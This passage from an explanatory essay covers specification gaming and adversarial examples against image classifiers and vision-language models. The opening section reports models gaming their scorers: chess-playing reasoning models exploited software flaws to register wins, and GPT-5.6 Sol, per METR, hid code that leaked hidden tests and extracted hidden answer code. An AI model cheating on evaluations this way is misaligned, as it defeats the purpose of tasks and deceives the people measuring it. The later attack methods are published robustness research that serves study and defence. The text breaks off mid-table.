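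Maier and colleagues describe two cases with hand-written scorers. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. More recently, reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to win against a chess program. They often exploited flaws in the software to register a win once they had inferred that they could not win by legal play. The boat program learned to circle through trial and error in training, whereas the chess models found the flaws while working on the task. A system that can examine its scorer and reason about it can find a flaw without trying a huge number of options.

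This is now a practical problem for people who measure what AI systems can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. An answer obtained this way may be correct, so a scorer that checks only the answer cannot reject it.

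METR summarises results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure depends mainly on how METR counts the model's cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
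| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three methods. METR also says that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

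The result is good evidence that a current model can satisfy a written scorer while defeating its purpose, on tasks that specialists designed to be hard to cheat on or at least meant to be solved honestly. It is weaker evidence for edge instantiation in the strict sense, because METR did not show that the model compared many solutions and chose the one with the highest score.

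## How adversarial examples are made and what kinds there are

The models METR tested found flaws in scorers written by hand. With a learned scorer, anyone who has the weights can look for flaws by calculation, and researchers have done this most thoroughly for image classifiers. For a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, they can usually compute a change that people don't notice but that makes the classifier label it wrong.

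### The discovery in 2013

Simpler classifiers had already failed this way. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the research to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Spammers did much the same by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of ordinary mail.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected deep neural networks to withstand small changes, because a small change to a photograph doesn't normally alter what it shows. To check, they took an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the classifier *f* give that label:

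minimise ‖*r*‖₂, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and every value of *x* + *r* lying between 0 and 1.

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for deep networks in general. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label *l*, adjusting the weighting until the classifier gave that label.

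They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, classified all of them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in which a computer usually stores a colour value. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

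Random noise did much less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

### How to compute a perturbation

An attacker reverses the training step by holding the weights fixed and using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓ*L*, to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

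Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)),

where *y* is the correct label and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The method measures the change by the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Suppose the gradient at three pixel values is 0.3, −0.002 and 0.1. The method raises the first and third by ε and lowers the second by ε, although the second hardly matters. Changing it costs nothing, because under the max norm a change to one value doesn't reduce what the attacker may do to the others.

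In their best-known example, a step with ε = 0.007 changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph of a panda. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports the new label as "gibbon". After GoogLeNet converts the image, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label *l* can instead subtract the sign of the gradient of the loss for *l*, which makes that label more probable.

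A single step doesn't always succeed. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), another survey, reports error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for pixel-change limits from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. Raising the limit sixteenfold made little difference, probably because a gradient computed at the original image is less accurate further away from it.

Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps and computing a new gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

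*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*))),

where α is the step size and Π moves any value that has gone over the budget back to the nearest permitted one. If a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, it can move to 102, 104, 106 and 108. It then stays at 108 as long as the gradient keeps the same sign, and comes down again if the sign changes. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, repeats the whole procedure from other starting points and keeps the most damaging result.

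Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The losses it reached were similar, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This doesn't rule out a few isolated points with higher loss, but it suggests that the attack gives a reasonable estimate of how badly a classifier can do when changes to the image are limited to a given size.

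### Why tiny changes can add up

A linear classifier shows how changes too small to see can have a large effect. Suppose a two-class model computes a score for "sandwich" by multiplying each pixel value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by a weight and adding up the results with a constant:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*, with probability *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)).

If the attacker raises every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every one with a negative weight by ε, all the changes push the score upwards. Goodfellow and colleagues give the total shift as ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of values and *m* is the average size of a weight. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with weights of size 0.01 and changes of 1/255, this is

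150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the picture starts with a 5% probability of being a sandwich, its score is −2.94. The attack raises the score to 2.96, which gives a probability of 95%.

If each value changes by the same amount but in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by ε*m*√*n*, or about 0.015. The probability stays at about 5%. Random changes would have to be 388 times larger to move the score as far as before, which is more than the full range of a pixel value. Random noise is therefore a poor test of how a classifier will respond to an attacker.

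With weights of size 0.001, the same attack would raise the probability only from 5% to about 9%. Small pictures have fewer values to add up, so attackers often need to change each value more. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a real model of this type that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST's 784-pixel pictures. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can easily read the altered digits. Deep networks only partly resemble this model, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are less linear in the direction of the sign method's step than in random directions.

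### Beyond small changes

A small perturbation is only one way to make a classifier and a person disagree. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the broad definition as an input *x*\* created so that

*f*(*x*\*) ≠ *O*(*x*\*),

where *O* gives the label that people would choose, or a "garbage class" if they would choose none. This definition is hard to use because someone has to label every image. Most researchers instead keep the change small and assume that people's answer stays the same.

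| Kind | How someone gets it | A person's answer | The classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Alter a photograph slightly | Panda | Gibbon |
| Fooling image | Search for a high score | No object | Starfish |
| Unaltered photograph | Select from many pictures | Alligator | Cliff |
| Image with a changed meaning | Redraw part of a picture | 5 | 3 |
| Image made from a concept | Generate a new picture | Corgi | A class the attacker chose |

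### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a classifier would assign to a class with high confidence, whether or not they resembled photographs. Their evolutionary program stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked a stored image, changed it at random, and replaced the stored image in any class where the new version scored higher. In some runs the program changed pixels separately, which produced images like television static. In others it changed a formula that generated regular patterns.

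| Training data of the classifier | Type of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 digits | Static or patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People would not have recognised most of these images, though some made sense once a person knew the label. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from such images, the classifier's confidence often fell a little. To that extent, "remote control" worked like "tall" for the classifier, because more buttons gave a higher score. People would consider a remote control with endless buttons a poor example.

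Part of the problem is that these classifiers must choose from a fixed list of classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network random noise, it assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98% of cases. When they replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could reject all ten, the rate fell only to 68%. The forced choice therefore explains some of the false positives but not most.

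Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with an added class for fooling images. On MNIST, the program was still finding images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, the median confidence that new fooling images reached dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class, because a similar program had drawn them. People had bred these pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and had named the objects in them. The classifier had apparently learned to reject a style of drawing, which is easier than learning which pictures show no recognisable object.

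### Photographs that nobody altered

A person can also find a classifier's mistakes by looking through enough ordinary pictures. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and deleted those that a common classifier, ResNet-50, got right. For dragonflies they started with 81,413 pictures. The first filter left 8,925, a second filter, for variety, left 1,452, and they chose 80 of these by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the selection, got about 2% of them right, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimated people's accuracy at about 90%.

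Many mistakes seemed to come from the surroundings. Classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Their answers for a series of pictures of a swimming alligator included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The 2% doesn't measure how often classifiers fail on ordinary photographs, since the collection contains only hard ones. But about one in nine dragonfly pictures survived the first filter, so such mistakes weren't especially rare, unless many of the pictures were unclear or mislabeled. Some later models do better. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) notes that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, performs robustly on natural photographs that differ from the standard test pictures.

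A companion collection, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 assigned each photograph to one of those classes with high confidence. These are false positives, like fooling images, but they show real things.

### Changes that alter only people's answers

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct answer has changed. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and some classifiers labelled both images as 3. To make such images automatically, their program took a digit, found the most similar picture of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and copied over parts of the difference. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program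 succeeded with 37% of its images, and people altering digits by hand succeeded with 88%.

They then tried these images on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test digits, it would always give the original's correct label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. It agreed with people on only 60% of the images from the program and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee held, but it rested on the assumption that people's answers would stay the same too. The mismatch can be more obvious in larger photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph. The noise was as large as the first change, measured by the norm in Szegedy's formula, but the goldfinch was still recognisable.

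### Images made from a whole concept

Image generators let an attacker make a new picture instead of altering an existing one. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, adjusted a generator to produce one particular subject, such as a certain corgi, in many poses and settings. They then steered it towards images that ResNet-50 would assign to another class. The probability of producing an image *x* is proportional to

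*p*ᵥ(*x*) × *p*𝒹(*x*),

where *p*𝒹 is high for images that look like the corgi and *p*ᵥ is high for images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class. In an attack that starts from one photograph, *p*𝒹 is high only near that photograph, so few images do well on both. Allowing any picture of the corgi gives the search far more to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues tested 26 subjects with 30 target classes each, and took the best of ten attempts for every pair. ResNet-50 assigned the target class to 97.8% of the resulting images, compared with 59.2% when they applied the same method to single pictures. In a user study, the images chosen by the more cautious of their two selection rules scored 0.97 for similarity to the original subject, and the single-picture images scored 0.80. Safety tests that use only small perturbation budgets can therefore miss failures, because a classifier could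 withstand every tiny change to one photograph of the corgi and still fail on a new photograph that looks normal.

### Which kinds are edge cases of a goal

If someone wants a picture of a starfish and judges success by the classifier's confidence, Nguyen's starfish image is an edge case. It meets the criterion, but people wouldn't accept it as a picture of a starfish. The way the program found it also fits the argument for edge instantiation, because the program only searched for higher scores. A robot that made sandwiches to get a high score from a "sandwich" classifier would be running a similar search on bread and filling, though with fewer possibilities, since it can't set every pixel separately.

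The panda is a weaker example than the fooling images. Strictly speaking, it is an edge case for "gibbon", because someone who wanted a picture of a gibbon would reject it. But the attacker wanted a wrong label on a particular photograph, and kept the change small so that the picture would still look like a panda. A machine searching for the best gibbon picture would have no reason to start from a panda or to stay within 1/255 of it. The panda shows that false positives can lie extremely close to ordinary photographs, but only the fooling images show that an unrestricted search would end at one.

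The 5 that a classifier still labels as a 3 is also a false positive for "3". This kind of error deserves more attention than it usually gets in this context, because it occurs in classifiers that resist small perturbations well. The pictures in ImageNet-O are false positives too, and finding them requires only a large enough supply of photographs, not an attacker.

### Transfer between models and into the physical world

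Biggio and Roli call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and black-box if the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the gradient directly. One option is to attack a similar model and hope that the result also fools the intended one.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20% error rate in a network with two layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused no errors. Some examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Fooling images transfer too. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to about 21% of the images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for GoogLeNet, which is a high rate given 1,000 possible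 labels.

Transfer is harder when the attacker needs the second model to give one particular wrong answer. For Zhang's images, the target class was among another model's five most probable answers in at most 11.5% of cases. The selection rule that transferred best scored lower in the user study, at 0.88.

An attack on a robot's camera also has to work when the camera views a physical object. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested altered images by printing them and photographing the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that such prints can keep their effect under those conditions, but that standard attacks are unreliable when the viewpoint changes. Its method optimises an object over many simulated views at once, and it produced a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier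 consistently labelled as a rifle. The same classifier recognised an unaltered model of the turtle nearly every time.

Printing can also destroy a perturbation. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), ordinary attacks with budgets of 2 to 16 out of 255 failed once the images were printed and photographed. Attacks that accounted for the distortions of printing and photography worked, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero. The test used printouts of only six images, so it shows that such attacks are possible but gives little evidence of how often they would succeed.

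### Current vision and vision-language models

Larger models and much more training data have not removed the problem. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts that name the possible classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy was 64.4% on unaltered images and 4.9% under attack. Fine-tuning with the simplest loss in the paper's comparison raised accuracy under attack to 30.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 45.6%.

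Vision-language models take pictures and text and answer in text. Many of them, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) works on this encoder alone, so the attacker need not compute gradients through the language model. This takes less computation, and it suggests that a capable language model gives limited protection if the encoder has turned the picture into misleading numbers.

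Some attacks need only small changes to an image. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (September 2026) describes how to replace what vision-language models report seeing in an image with something the attacker chose, using changes of at most 4/255. The attack needs the model's weights, and the researchers say it applies mainly to models with public weights that receive images directly. They did not test whether the altered images work on other models or survive being compressed and saved again. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused errors in closed models too.

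Training a model to resist one kind of adversarial example can make it more vulnerable to another. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* found that versions of CLIP trained to resist small perturbations could be more vulnerable to naturally occurring hard cases, even when their accuracy on standard ImageNet pictures was comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues had found something similar in 2019. Adversarial training, which means training on inputs chosen to make the current model fail, reduced accuracy on their unaltered photographs.

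## Why image classifiers have adversarial examples

Researchers don't agree on why classifiers fail this way. The linear explanation shows how tiny changes can add up, but it seems incomplete. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that attacks which recompute the gradient after every step work better than single-step attacks, so networks' nonlinearity must matter too.

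In later explanations, the cause lies in the photographs, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the number of images a classifier accepts, or the way networks store what they learn. Better data and training should bring a classifier closer to what people mean if the cause is error. But if the cause is in the photographs, a classifier could label new ones almost perfectly and still have learned something other than what people mean.

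### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples come from patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function *f* that gives a number for each image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

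E[*y* *f*(*x*)] > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of *y* *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a feature and the label are each always +1 or −1, and they match on 90% of pictures, so their product averages 0.8. If an attacker can shift the feature by only 0.1, the average falls to 0.7 at worst, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 3, the average can fall to −2.2, and the feature points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish it from a robust one, because the loss depends only on how well the features predict the labels.

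To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures that all seem to have the wrong label. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, deer and trucks. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Choose a new label for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, turns every cat into a deer.
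3. Alter each photograph slightly, so that the classifier gives it the new label while people still see the old object.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
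| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a classifier that learned what cats look like from this training set would call every cat in the test set a deer. To recognise real deer, the trained classifier must have used something in the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of deer. The perturbations were small, typically about two of the 255 steps for each colour value.

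If different networks learn the same non-robust features, this would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the set with the fixed rule. The kinds that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original classifier.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same values as the training photograph in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained classifier. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy and some resistance to attacks. When they made the pictures with an ordinary classifier instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. So the vulnerability comes partly from the dataset, not from the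 training method alone.

### The replies in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. One comment, Goh (2019), *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that visible patterns could account for part of the result with random labels. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels the feature is uncorrelated with the label at first, but the attack moves it slightly towards whichever label the picture received, and a new classifier can learn from this correlation. A classifier trained on the random labels using only ten robust features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. When the labels followed the fixed rule instead, the score was 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the objection does not undermine that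 stronger version of the experiment.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations mattered. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of the test pictures right, and collected the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong. A new network, trained only on these unaltered pictures and the first network's wrong answers, got 49.7% of the test pictures right. Wallace also had a classifier for handwritten digits label pictures of clothing as digits. A second network, trained on the clothing pictures with those labels, classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace argued that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so a new network trained on them can partly reconstruct the original.

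Engstrom and colleagues replied that this reconstruction would be useless on real photographs unless the first network relied on patterns that occur in them. That seems right, so Wallace's result doesn't refute their main claim. The result does show that learning from wrong labels isn't specific to adversarial examples.

The most important objection is Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran altered pictures so that one classifier would give a chosen wrong label while ten others, trained separately for the same task, kept giving the correct one. This procedure should remove from the perturbation any patterns that all such classifiers learn. The table compares the result with projected gradient descent, the standard attack, for changes of at most 8/255. As before, the training labels follow a fixed rule.

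| Measure | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Produces the same wrong label in a new classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the altered pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Test answers that follow the false labelling rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's pictures mostly learned to call cats deer, as a person would if taught from the same pictures. The same classifier therefore has some adversarial examples that contain useful patterns and others that are plain errors, and the attack determines which kind results. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, and said they had never meant that useful features explain every case, only that removing the errors would not eliminate all adversarial examples.

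Nakkiran also built a task that a classifier can learn without becoming vulnerable to small changes. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier could withstand pixel changes of up to 0.9. But when a large network was trained until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier.

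### Correct about the data, wrong about what people meant

Ilyas and colleagues show mathematically why a good classifier may rely on fragile patterns. Suppose a bakery's slicing machine leaves ridges on the bread that are too faint to notice, and every sandwich in the training set comes from this bakery. A classifier can measure brightness and ridges. Brightness differs between sandwiches and other things by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Ridges differ by only 0.05, but their standard deviation is 0.01. The ridges separate the classes by five standard deviations and brightness by one, so the most accurate classifier relies almost entirely on the ridges. If the two measurements follow independent normal distributions and the classes are equally common, changing the ridges by about 0.03 is enough to make this classifier mislabel a typical sandwich. Changing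 the brightness alone would take 13 units.

Ridges do predict sandwiches in these photographs, and they would in any number of new photographs from the same bakery. But this classifier hasn't learned the intended concept, because no one who labelled the pictures would count a shoe with ridges drawn on it as a sandwich. Labelled examples always fit many rules. The relabelled datasets show that even a rule that keeps working on thousands of new photographs can depend heavily on things people don't notice, so it may not be close to what people meant.

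These patterns may not all be invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people tried to guess what label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them. Perhaps people can notice some of the patterns when they have a reason to look, though they may notice a pattern without accepting the picture as an instance of the class.

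Salvatore and colleagues object that treating these features as legitimate means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. But Ilyas and colleagues also say that people have to build their own assumptions into training if they want classifiers to use the features humans use, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about emphasis.

### Rare errors that lie close to everything

A classifier can also have adversarial examples when it makes almost no errors and the data contain no fragile patterns. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a classifier has to decide which of two spheres in 500-dimensional space a point is on. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so only a point's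 distance from the centre matters.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate on each sphere is below about 3 in 10 million. They also searched for errors with projected gradient descent, starting from random points and rescaling after each step to stay on the sphere. This search did find errors, and those on the inner sphere were on average only 0.18 from where the search started. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

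A simpler network shows what goes wrong. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, and it assigns a point to the inner sphere if

α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀² < 1,

where the *z*s are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the αs depend on the weights. The network makes no errors exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 αs were outside this range, yet 20 million test points again revealed no errors. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

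This is because a random point on the inner sphere has squared coordinates of about 1/500 each, so the sum is close to the average of all the αs, and αs that are too high cancel those that are too low. But if α₁ is 1.2, the point with *z*₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere gives a sum of 1.2, and the network assigns it to the wrong sphere. A random sample will almost never include such a point, but a search can move towards it.

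Training may even create such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started this network with all its αs in the correct range and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The average loss on typical points depends little on whether every α is correct.

They also proved that errors this close are not a peculiarity of neural networks. If a classifier gets a share *p* of the inner sphere right, with *p* at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

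Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. In 500 dimensions this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Doubling the distance requires an error rate below 2 in a million.

The proof depends on how a sphere's area is distributed. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point above or below any equator has a standard deviation of only 0.045, so nearly all of the area is close to that equator. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around a pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of 0.10, near most of the other points. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three kinds, and in those with measurable error rates, the distances from other points to the errors were close to the theoretical maximum.

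So on this task, the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to reduce its errors. This can be done, as the ellipsoid network reached a perfect solution with 50 million training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another method for producing a robust classifier for the two spheres.

The relation between error rate and distance to the nearest error is looser for photographs, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for the handwritten digits of MNIST that covers 1% of the pictures, with an average distance of 6.59 from a picture to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. A classifier could therefore be much more robust on MNIST without making fewer ordinary errors.

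### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Some theorems suggest that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point in the class lies close to its boundary, whatever shape the boundary has. Even if the classifier labels such a point correctly, a small change can move it into another class. The paper also covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

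These results are valid, but they seem unlikely to explain the failures of real classifiers. A theorem that holds for every boundary also holds for the one that people draw. If its conditions applied to photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, a tiny change to nearly any photograph of a cat could make people see something else. Such changes normally don't affect people's answers. So either photographs take up too little of the space for the theorem to apply, or the changes it guarantees are large enough to see. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

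### Concepts that accept too much

Gilmer's errors are a tiny share of the points that the task can produce. Salvatore and colleagues look instead at all possible images, most of which resemble static, and ask how many of them a classifier accepts. They define the perceptual manifold of a class *c* as the set of images to which the classifier assigns that class with high confidence, usually above 90%:

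{*x* in [0, 1]ᴰ : *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9},

where *D* is the number of values in an image. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, and stop when it passes the threshold.

They then measure in how many directions the sampled images vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the participation ratio is

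(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 3 for three directions with equal variance, but only about 1.4 if the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, because most of the variation is then along one direction.

| Classifier and class | Values in an image | Dimension of the accepted images | Dimension of natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
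| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | no such photographs |

A second measure uses the distances between neighbouring samples to estimate the number of independent ways to move within a set. The estimate is about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the images that the standard network accepts.

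For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues accepted only images that the model scored at 0.6 or higher as a match for the text. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a simple description, barely more than the 0.25 that random noise gets. The images in CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to people, but CLIP scores them about twice as high as real photographs of bedrooms. This is edge instantiation in a model trained on a huge collection of images and texts. The prompt of random letters gave a set of about the same dimension, so a set's dimension has little to do with the meaning of the prompt.

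According to Salvatore and colleagues, a set that extends in nearly every direction fills so much of the space that any image is close to it, including photographs of other things. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072. An attack that changes every value by 8/255, however, moves an image a squared distance of only about 3. So the example shows that images get closer to the set as it gains dimensions, but it doesn't explain why perturbations as small as real ones are enough.

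Their measurements on 18 real CIFAR-10 classifiers are better evidence. The classifiers ranged from one with no resistance to attacks to some of the most robust available. The sets of inputs accepted by the more robust classifiers clearly had lower dimension. The squared distance from random noise to the set was about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension, and it fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Even the most robust classifiers' sets had a participation ratio of about 250.

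### Natural photographs as a stand-in for the human concept

The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions is for photographs, but people also accept other images as pictures of a cat. They still see the cat after slight, independent noise is added to every colour value, and this noise can vary the picture in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, then, the set of images people accept has as many dimensions as the set the classifier accepts. Salvatore and colleagues infer from a gap in dimension that classifiers accept exponentially more images than people do, but this doesn't follow if both sets have full dimension.

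The participation ratio is less sensitive to a little noise. Suppose photographs of cats vary equally in ten directions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for each colour value, and someone blends each of them with random noise:

| Share of noise in the blend | Participation ratio |
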